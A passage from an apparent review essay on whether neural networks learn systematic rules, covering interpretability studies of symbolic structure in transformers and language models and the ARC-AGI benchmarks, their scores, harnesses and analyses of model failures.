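Changes in training have made a large difference even without a new architecture. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network was a standard transformer, and He and colleagues changed only the training problems. Griffiths and colleagues report that newer architectures alone do not produce systematic generalisation, even when the training data follow the rules perfectly. For problems of moderate size, the data therefore seem to be the main cause of success and failure. Models tend to recombine parts successfully when the parts occur in many different combinations and the training rewards combining them, and tend to fail when a part has appeared in only one setting or a necessary skill is missing.

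The architecture is most plausibly at fault when models fail on deeply nested expressions. Wei defines structural generalisation as giving the right value to every expression that a finite set of rules can build, however deeply nested. One of his examples is the sentence "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". The innermost part, "it is not the case that false", is true. This makes "both true and it is not the case that false" true, which makes the whole sentence true. Each value depends on the values nested inside it, so the calculation follows a tree. This is the same task as evaluating logical formulas of any length, which a single pass through a transformer cannot do if TC0 and NC1 differ.

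Wei connects this to SLOG, a test of interpreting sentences with unfamiliar structures. Transformers scored 40.6 per cent on it. A hybrid system, in which a network predicted which words combine and a hand-written program then computed the meaning, scored 70.8 per cent. Wei compares the hybrid to a student who already has half the answers. The comparison is fair, because the higher score does not show that the hybrid's network learned more.

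However, the theorem does not explain the transformers' low score, because SLOG's nesting stops at twelve levels and Wei accepts that a transformer could in principle give the right answer on any finite test. The failures are more likely to come from training. Wei cites a finding that T5, an older language model, learned to interpret one type of nested phrase only down to the depth included in its extra training examples.

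A model's architecture limits how deep a structure it can evaluate in a single pass. The model can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate values, if it has learned a method that works at greater depths than those in its training data.

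## Whether networks contain symbols and rules

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network could implement a symbol system. A network's answers alone cannot show whether it does, but researchers can get better evidence by examining the intermediate numbers it computes and by changing some to see how the answer changes. They have used these methods to study how networks store structures such as sentences, and what procedures networks apply to them.

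### The binding problem

A network represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add the vectors of its words. Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "chase" is (0, 1) and "dogs" is (3, 1). Then "cats chase dogs" is (4, 4), and so is "dogs chase cats", because the order of addition makes no difference. A network that only added vectors would also represent 4 − 7 and 7 − 4 by the same vector. To tell them apart, it needs a way to attach each item to its position. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

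One solution is to have a separate vector for every pair, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. But this takes a great many vectors, and nothing links the two vectors for cats. In 1987 Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product representation, which builds each pair out of reusable parts. The elements of a structure are its fillers and their positions are its roles. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The tensor product f ⊗ r is a table containing every number in f multiplied by every number in r. Adding the tables for all the pairs represents the whole structure. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version with one more step:

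E = W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

Here W is a fixed set of multipliers that combines the numbers and changes how many there are, and b is a fixed list of numbers added to the result.

Pairs of letters make a small example. Let the fillers be A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). For the pair CA:

- C in first place is 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0).
- A in second place is 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1).
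- The sum is (3, 1), whereas AC would give (1, 3).

Vectors in real networks are harder to read than these, and W and b allow for that. Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x + y, x − y) and b is (0, 5). CA then becomes (4, 7) and AC becomes (4, 3). The letters are not obvious from (4, 7), but subtracting b leaves (4, 2), and the only two numbers with a sum of 4 and a difference of 2 are 3 and 1. A later layer can undo the mixing in the same way, since layers multiply and add.

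### Replacing an encoding with a formula

McCoy and colleagues, who include Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks learn to store structure in this way without anyone building it in. Their method, called DISCOVER, has three steps:

1. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are. For the list Q M Z, the fillers might be the letters and the roles their places counted from the left.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the vectors that the trained network computes.
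3. The researchers put the formula's vectors into the network in place of its own and count how often the final output is still completely right.

The formula is much less flexible than a network, so it may not work. For example, if roles are counted from the left, changing the first letter from Q to V must change the vector by the same amount whatever the other letters are.

In the first tests, networks of four designs learned to copy a list of one to six letters, reverse it, or take letters alternately from its two ends. A formula whose roles recorded each letter's distance from both ends had an average accuracy above 0.99 in eleven of the twelve combinations of design and task, and 0.973 in the twelfth. A formula that ignored order did badly. One that labelled each letter by its neighbours always did worse than the one based on distance, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. When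 the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, the formula that ignored order worked fairly well. The networks seem to have relied on order mainly when the task required it.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 to Google's Gemma 3. They took the vector each model computed for the full stop after a sentence or a list of words, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from it. With suitable roles, the formula's vectors worked about as well as the models' own, and sometimes better. For grammatically varied sentences in the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the reconstruction was right 71 per cent of the time with the model's vectors and 96 per cent with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the model storing the structure imprecisely and the formula supplying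 a cleaner copy.

That experiment shows that the structure is present, but not that the language model uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers took six tasks, replaced GPT-OSS-20b's vectors for every word and symbol of a problem in all its layers, and let the model produce the answer. The table gives the model's accuracy with its own vectors.

| Task | Example | Correct answer | Accuracy (%) |
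|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + −6 × 3 | −11 | Over 96 |
| Syllogisms | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. | No gamblers are polite agents. | 76 |
| Running code | Put Q at the front of the list S, M, V | Q, S, M, V | Over 96 |
| Active to passive | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. | 94 |
| Past to present | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. | Over 96 |
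| Statement to question | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? | Over 96 |

Accuracy was almost the same with the formula's vectors. The largest average gap was 2.36 per cent, in arithmetic. The roles that worked best were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in list x", and the vector for each word had to include information about the words before it.

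### Moving a word inside the network

If the model uses these structures, changing one part of a vector should change the answer in a predictable way. For the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer", for example, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's term for "clever" as an adjective describing the subject and added its term for "clever" describing the object. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "The doctor helped the clever lawyer". In the past-to-present task, edits that moved an adjective had the intended effect 98 per cent of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, including changes to numbers and lists, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

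To test whether the edits depend on grammar or only change a word's place in the sequence, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that move a word between the same two places but change its grammatical role differently. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", "popular" can move from fifth to eighth place. In the first sentence it ends up describing the object, while in the second it moves from the object to a phrase that describes the object. Edits worked at least 94 per cent of the time on the sentences they were designed for. On the other sentence in the pair they mostly failed, although with some relative clauses they worked up to 61 per cent of the time. Grammar therefore matters, but word order seems to have some influence too.

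McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model combines fillers with roles systematically or has a separate code for each pair. They fitted the formula without some of the pairs, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, the formula could match the n unfamiliar fillers to their positions only by chance, and would be right at most once in n! attempts, or one in 24 for four fillers. For GPT-OSS-20b it did much better than this on every task except arithmetic. In the runs used to tune the method, each problem had two unseen pairs, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Accuracy was 94 per cent for syllogisms and about 100 per cent for code and the three language tasks, but 43 per cent for arithmetic.

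The model may have seen the unseen pairs during its own training, even though they were new to the formula, so this test does not show that the model can handle new combinations. In earlier experiments by other researchers, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network orderly vectors only for the combinations that occur in its data. If so, a network can store familiar sentences systematically and still fail on a new combination such as "jump twice".

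They also acknowledge two broader limits. First, the experimenter has to supply the roles, so the method can confirm a hypothesis about structure but does not find the structure unaided. A formula with more detailed roles than the network uses can also succeed, because it contains everything the network needs. Second, the study concerns how networks store structure and does not explain how they compute it. In the arithmetic test, for example, the formula supplied a representation of 7 + −6 × 3, but GPT-OSS-20b still had to work out that the answer is −11. It could have done this by following a rule or by combining many shortcuts.

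### Addition on a set of dials

The clearest example of a learned procedure comes from a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They used 113 numbers instead of 12, and trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums.

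The network represented each of the two numbers, a and b, as an angle on each of several dials that turn at different speeds. It combined the angles using rules of trigonometry such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scored every possible answer c by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the dials, where w is a dial's speed. Every cosine is 1 when c is correct, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

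A 12-hour clock shows why one dial is not enough. With a dial that turns 30 degrees per hour, the correct answer to 9 + 5, which is 2 o'clock, scores 1, but 3 o'clock scores almost as high, at 0.87. A second dial that turns 150 degrees per hour also gives 2 o'clock a score of 1, but gives 3 o'clock −0.87. Adding the scores from both dials gives 2 o'clock a total of 2 and 3 o'clock a total of 0, and no other wrong answer totals more than 1.

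Nanda and colleagues found these waves in the network's parameters and activations. When they removed almost everything else from the computation, the network still gave the right answers. They also found that the network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. The wave-based procedure formed gradually while the memorised answers were still in place, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply only later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

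This network meets the mechanism standard because a single procedure produces its answers to sums that were not in its training data. But the procedure only works for addition modulo 113, and the network cannot take the number 200 as an input.

### Variables in a language model

A similar question arises for large language models, which are much harder to analyse. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In each problem, the model read two examples of a pattern and completed a third. For example, after "cup ball cup" and "sun pen sun", "key hat" should continue with "key". This pattern is called ABA, and other problems used ABB. Marcus and others had used the same kind of pattern in 1999 to argue that infants learn abstract rules. The tokens given to Llama were random,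 so associations between particular words could not help, and the model was right 95 per cent of the time.

Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads:

- In early layers, some heads compare the last word of each example with the words before it. They pass on which position it matches but not which word it is, so that "cup" and "sun" both become something like the variable A.
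- In middle layers, other heads use the sequence of variables to predict that the next one is also A.
- In later layers, a third group finds the word that A stands for in the unfinished example, which is "key".

To test this account, they compared prompts containing examples such as "cup ball cup" and "ball cup cup". Both examples end in "cup", but it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. Copying the activations for that last word from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Since the word was the same in both, the activations must have carried information about its role.

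This is good evidence that Llama 3 uses variables for this task. But the task involves only two rules about repetition, so the model may solve other problems differently.

Other evidence suggests that a single model uses different methods for problems that look alike. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave models tasks that combine two steps, such as finding the opposite of a word and translating that opposite into Spanish. They converted the activations at each layer of a small Llama 3 model into words, as if that layer were the last. A model that works in two steps should go from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico", and on this task the intermediate word usually did appear. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, there was almost no trace of the director's name, even when the year was correct.

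In 82 per cent of the examples, the signal for the intermediate answer was either clearly present or almost absent. The signal was usually weak on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's vector came close to the vector for the final answer, so the model could reach that answer without the intermediate step. Even when the signal was missing, the model could have computed the intermediate answer and stored it in a form the method does not detect. However, a second way of reading the activations gave similar results, as did experiments that altered them.

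Models that could do both steps also could not always combine them. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20 to 100 per cent of the combined problems, depending on the task, even when it could do each step separately. On a smaller set of tasks, the failure rate for Llama 3 models fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, failed on 18 per cent.

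### Heuristics and impossible streets

Arithmetic in language models looks less like a single procedure. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how several models, including Llama 3, answer short problems without writing out steps. They traced most of the models' accuracy to a small share of the neurons, the individual units inside a layer. Each of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as an answer within some range or with a certain remainder after division, and made matching answers more probable. Switching off the neurons for one pattern mainly reduced accuracy on problems that fit that pattern.

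Suppose some neurons raise the probability of answers from 150 to 159, and others raise the probability of answers ending in 8. For 226 − 68, both groups raise the probability of 158, the correct answer, although neither carries out subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It may be related to the arithmetic exception in McCoy and colleagues' test of unseen pairs, since a model that relies on many narrow patterns has less need for a uniform way of attaching numbers to positions. But this is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and methods.

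A network can also perform well with a poor model of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The transformers almost always proposed legal turns and usually reached the destination. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' directions contained streets that do not exist, some running over others.

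The errors in the map made detours difficult for a transformer trained on shortest routes. When it was forced to detour at 1 per cent of turns, its share of successful journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds. A transformer trained on random routes did much better, probably because its training routes crossed the city in many more directions. Darwiche's driver with a list of turns fails at a closed road for a similar reason.

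In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational forces acting on the planets. A system that had already learned Newton's law should easily learn to predict these forces, including in other solar systems. But the forces the transformer predicted followed no sensible law, and the equation that fitted them best changed from one set of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues concluded that it had learned heuristics specific to predicting orbits.

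The result is convincing evidence that the transformer had not learned Newton's law, but it could still have learned another kind of rule. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them with a force. A system that had learned Kepler's laws could predict a planet's path without representing forces.

### A rule or a good approximation

These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different things. A model can store "7 + −6 × 3" in an orderly structure and then use heuristics to work out the answer. Models also learn different methods for different tasks, depending on what works on the training data. A network can also contain two methods at once, as Nanda and colleagues' network did when it was forming the dials but still had its memorised answers.

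A network can score equally well on an ordinary test by using a rule or a large enough collection of heuristics. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, demonstrated this with small networks trained on ABA and ABB patterns. They edited the activations for one word to switch its role from A to B, or the reverse, and measured how often the network then gave the answer that the other rule required. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and only two rules, networks that had reached 95 per cent accuracy gave that answer only 5 per cent of the time. When the training included ten rules, they gave it 95 per cent of the time. Much longer training on two rules also raised the rate sharply, so the networks had started with a statistical shortcut and developed variables later.

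In another experiment, Li and Webb tested for shortcuts using problems on which a shortcut would give the wrong answer. They let each token appear only as A or only as B during training, then reversed these assignments in the test, which should not affect a network that has learned the rule. Networks with a large vocabulary passed, but those with the small vocabulary failed, although they had done well on new problems with the original assignments. Variety in the data mattered more than the design of the network. Even a simple network without attention responded correctly to the edits in all five training runs when its vocabulary was large.

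The New York study suggests a third test. If two routes end at the same corner and have the same destination, a network should accept the same directions from there. A network that allows a turn after one route and rejects it after the other has no consistent representation of the corner. This test applies the requirement for abstraction to a network's internal states, and it can reveal a fault even when the network completes every journey in the test data.

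None of these tests gives a simple yes or no for a large model. In a program that works with symbols, changing a variable always has the expected effect, whereas McCoy and colleagues' edits to GPT-OSS-20b worked about nine times in ten. Some failures may come from their formula, which is only fitted to the model. They think networks most likely implement symbol systems approximately. This position lies between Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a successful network must implement a symbol system and the connectionist view that theories of the mind can do without symbols. A system that is not strictly symbolic may also handle the irregular parts of language better.

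## Inferring a rule from a few examples

Most of the networks described so far learned their rules from thousands of training examples. People often need only two or three, and Chollet's ARC puzzles test whether a machine can infer a rule from that few.

### A puzzle with coloured grids

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one further input grid. The solver has to produce the output for that grid, with every cell correct. Here is an invented puzzle that is small enough to print, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

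```
Example 1            Example 2
. . . . .            G G G . G G G
. G G G .            G . G . G . .
. G . G .            G G G . G G G
. G G G .
```

becomes              becomes
. . . . .            G G G . G G G
. G G G .            G Y G . G . .
. G Y G .            G G G . G G G
. G G G .

Test input
. G G G G
. G . . G
. G G . G
. . G G G
```

A solver might proceed as follows:

1. Compare the inputs with the outputs. The green cells stay the same, and one black cell in each example turns yellow.
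2. Propose a rule. In the first example the yellow cell has green above and below it, so perhaps every such cell turns yellow.
3. Check the rule against the second example. The shape on the right also has black cells with green above and below, but they stay black. A better rule is that a black cell turns yellow when green cells enclose it.
4. Apply the new rule. The green loop in the test input encloses three black cells, so all three turn yellow.

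Both examples also fit another rule, which colours a black cell only when all four of its neighbours are green. That rule would leave the test grid unchanged, because each of the three black cells touches another black cell. To choose the intended rule, the solver needs to share some of the puzzle writer's preferences.

Chollet designed the puzzles to defeat memorisation. Each has its own rule, so a stored answer to one doesn't help with another, and the organisers keep the test puzzles secret. The grids can have up to 30 rows and columns and ten colours, which allows about 10⁹⁰⁰ grids of the largest size. The rules draw on basic notions that nearly everyone has, such as objects, counting and symmetry, rather than on school knowledge.

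### Scores on the grid puzzles

According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI approaches stayed below 20 per cent on the original puzzles until 2024. That year's competition winner, working within a fixed computing budget, reached 55.5 per cent. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, as the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the original private puzzles, according to the foundation's technical report on its 2024 competition.

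The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its rules more often combine several steps or depend on context. In May, o3 scored 3.0 per cent on it. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition reached 24.03 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 95.0 per cent in September and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent in November.

People average about 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, points out that it is unclear which set of puzzles this figure covers, so it may not be accurate to within a few points. Even so, a model that scores 95 per cent is well ahead of the average person on puzzles of this kind.

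### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Later levels combine the earlier mechanics into harder problems. The public can play 25 of the games, and the foundation keeps the other 110 for its own tests and for competitions.

The score is higher when a system needs fewer actions. Under the formula in *Schema* (2026), if a typical person completes a level in *h* actions and the system takes *a* actions, the level scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 1.15. The game score is the average over all levels, with each level weighted by its number. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

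Suppose a game has three levels, weighted 1, 2 and 3. A system matches the human number of actions on the first level, takes twice as many on the second and fails the third. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25)/6, or 25 per cent. A system that finished every level with twice the human number of actions would also score 25 per cent, so a low score can come from extra actions as well as from failure.

The claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means only that each game was beaten by at least two people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any game they played. On the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) reached the end. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the fourteen who played another did. The human action count for each level is the median among players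 who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The best models scored far below that at first, but improved quickly:

| Month in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
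| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 95.0 | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | – | 99.9 |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

The foundation's results list omits the harness used for each score. Its entry for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches the score from the provider's harness, so the October and November scores may not be comparable with the score of 62.7.

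### What the harness changes

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In a game-based test, it shows the model each new screen, passes the model's action to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still read.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders examined why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on the benchmark. After every action, the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh at each move. Bigio and Sanders kept the reasoning. Instead of deleting old material, they used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history and continues from the summary. The score on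 the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on hidden games with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the provider's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

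TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. That is still an eightfold improvement in two months.

Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This distinction seems right, because a strategy hand-coded for a known game supplies part of the solution, while keeping a model's reasoning between moves adds no information about the game. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the higher figure is the better comparison with people. The lower figure is useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions,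 and for seeing how well a model manages when it must decide for itself what to write down.

### Three errors in 160 runs

The early failures are informative because the foundation recorded what the models wrote as they played. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two models that had scored 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

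The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target picture. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified that one button turned the bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves on that theory. In other runs, models mistook games for Tetris, Pong and Frogger.

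The third error was winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and did not complete it. It scored 2.04 per cent for the game. The scoring limits the credit for a lucky win, since completing only the first of seven levels earns at most 1/28 of the total, or 3.6 per cent.

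Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right one among several but did not act on it. The finding about GPT-5.5 comes from separate runs in a mode that asked for more explanation, because its scored runs did not include its reasoning. The harness may also have contributed to these failures. A model that loses its reasoning after each move is likely to reopen questions it has already settled, as GPT-5.5 did when it recognised a mirror effect and then guessed four unrelated games. Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for why a model would mistake the game for Breakout at all.

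Astra's results suggest that these errors no longer determine the outcome of such games. At maximum effort in the provider's harness, it needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, which would not be possible for a player still testing a Breakout theory. Its notes used its own shorthand for objects, controls and planned moves, such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the mechanisms on the screen. But ARC Prize's account of Astra does not count errors as the earlier analysis did, so it is unclear how often the model still starts with a wrong theory and then drops it. In the standard harness, Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum.

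### Right answers from the wrong rule

A solver can produce a correct grid without finding the intended rule. If the test input in the invented puzzle had been another ring around a single cell, the rules "enclosed by green" and "green on all four sides" would have given the same answer.

ConceptARC, which Arsenii Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023, makes such shortcuts easier to detect. It groups simple puzzles under 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, and presents each concept in several variations. A system that has grasped the concept should solve every variation, but one that relies on a shortcut will probably fail some.

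In 2025 Mitchell's group used these puzzles to test o3 and other reasoning models, asking for both the output grid and the rule in words. When the grids were presented as text, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial features far more often than people's did. For instance, the text version gives each colour a number, and a rule about the size of that number can fit the examples even though it would mean nothing to someone looking at the picture.

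When the models received images, their accuracy fell sharply, but many of their stated rules were right. In these cases, they had apparently inferred the rule but failed to produce the correct grid. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' ability to infer rules from text and underestimated their ability to infer them from images.

Choosing an unintended rule that fits all the examples is not a mistake in logic, and the rule a model or person states may not be the one that produced the answer. The results are still good evidence that models and people favoured different rules in 2025. Researchers would have to examine stated rules in the same way to learn whether this is still true of the models of late 2026, because a score of 95 per cent does not show which rules a model favoured.

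ARC-AGI-3 partly protects against wrong rules, because later levels recombine what earlier ones introduced. The teleporting theory held up on one level but failed on the next. A model that completes every level efficiently must have rules that work at least on those levels.

### Letter strings in altered alphabets

Psychologists had an earlier version of this dispute, over letter-string puzzles such as this one: if "a b c" becomes "a b d", what does "i j k" become? Most people answer "i j l", having inferred that the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, which they had not trained on the tasks, matched or beat university students on problems like this and several other kinds of analogy. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged from ordinary training on text.

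Martha Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the familiar alphabet was helping. They gave people and GPT models problems that used either a reordered alphabet, printed in the question, or symbols in place of letters. In an alphabet that begins x, l, k, w, b, f, z, the change from "x l k" to "x l w" follows the same rule as before, so "w b f" should become "w b z". People did nearly as well as with the normal alphabet, but the models did much worse.

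Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems required counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to find each letter's place in an unfamiliar list and count from there. The language models of the time counted badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting performed about as well as people.

The reply shows that the models failed partly because they miscounted, which is a different problem from being unable to infer the rule. But people managed without code, so their ability transferred more easily to the new alphabet. The models in this exchange are now several generations old, and the dispute is interesting mainly because it separates inferring a rule from having the skills to apply it.

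### Logical rules and altered systems

Alyssa Loo, Ellie Pavlick and Roman Feiman at Brown University compared how people and language models learn a rule over many attempts. The participant sees shapes of various colours and sizes and has to learn which ones an invented adjective describes. The rule might be "blue", or "blue or a triangle". After each choice, the participant finds out whether it was right and can revise their guess about the rule.

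Feiman wanted to know whether people and models learn the rule in a similar way and make similar mistakes as they do. In the best earlier account of human learning on this task, a symbolic one, the learner combines logical parts such as "and", "or" and "not" into possible rules and weighs them by probability. Loo and colleagues found that language models matched people's behaviour at least as well as this account did. Feiman told The Brown Daily Herald, in *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find*, that the models were the most human-like of the systems they compared, though not always the most accurate. He had believed the arguments from the 1980s that neural networks could not reason logically, but the study changed his mind.

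Jake Russin, a researcher at Brown who was not involved in the study, told the same newspaper that training on human text rewards a model for imitating human thinking. Similar mistakes could therefore come from imitation rather than shared principles. His objection limits what the study can show about minds, but it matters less for the narrower question of whether a network can learn a logical rule from feedback, since a model that imitates rule learning well enough to apply the right rule has still learned the rule.

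In a harder test, Elenchos, a model must find the hidden cause of a system's odd behaviour (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*). The model receives a formal system and a second version of it in which some rules may have been changed, and must decide whether any were and, if so, which. One of the systems is the lambda calculus, a small language in which every calculation consists of substituting one expression into another.

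Suppose a calculator works correctly except that multiplying by zero returns the other number. Anyone who enters 3 × 0 and gets 3 knows that something is wrong, but identifying the altered rule is harder, because a calculator that treats every 0 as a 1 would give the same result. Telling the two apart requires further trials, such as 3 + 0, which gives 3 on the first calculator and 4 on the second.

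The models often noticed that a system had changed but had trouble identifying how. When several changes interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. This resembles the first error in the ARC-AGI-3 runs, where models saw what an action did but missed the rule behind it. Steiglechner and colleagues also found that more reasoning brought only modest gains, though they call this evidence preliminary. Their study appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, so its results may understate what later models can do.

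### Why the scores rose

Expensive search is one explanation for the rising scores. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the original puzzles with six attempts at each, at a cost of about $27 per puzzle. It reached 87.5 per cent with 1,024 attempts, which took 172 times as much computing. If the price rose in proportion, each puzzle cost about $4,600. ARC Prize (2025) identified the main advance of the following year as a related method, the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it and revises it. This suits grid puzzles because the system can test any proposed rule on the example pairs before it answers.

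Search explains some of the early gains but not the later trend, since prices fell as scores rose. According to the forum post on human baselines, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per puzzle. Astra's action counts show that it did not win its games by trying everything. Trying everything had worked on some early versions of the games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*, and the designers set out to make later versions resistant to it. A model can still search in its private reasoning, which the action counts don't include, but searching helps only if the model can propose the right rule at some point.

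A second explanation is practice on similar puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde tests how far such practice can go by training a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training took an hour and a half and used the public training puzzles and the example pairs of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The model solved 44 per cent of the public test set but only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Each test puzzle has a new rule, but Vakde notes that every concept in those puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

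Large models have seen such material. In late 2025 staff at ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a company can still train its models on thousands of puzzles of the same type. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but did poorly on the games, which fits the idea that skill with grid puzzles is partly specific to them.

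The third explanation is that the models have become better at abstraction. The strongest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, where Astra worked out the rules of hidden games, wrote them down in a form it could plan with, and carried them from one level to the next. Practice on other games probably helped, but it could not have taught Astra the rules of these games. It also cannot explain why the same model gained 37 points when the harness preserved its reasoning. The foundation calls the results a milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

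Chollet's own standard is to judge a system's skill relative to all the experience behind it. The action counts in ARC-AGI-3 measure experience within a game but not earlier practice. Astra now needs fewer actions than a typical person. The human testers had played other games before, but only OpenAI knows how many games, or descriptions of games, went into training Astra.

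## Whether reasoning survives changes to the problem

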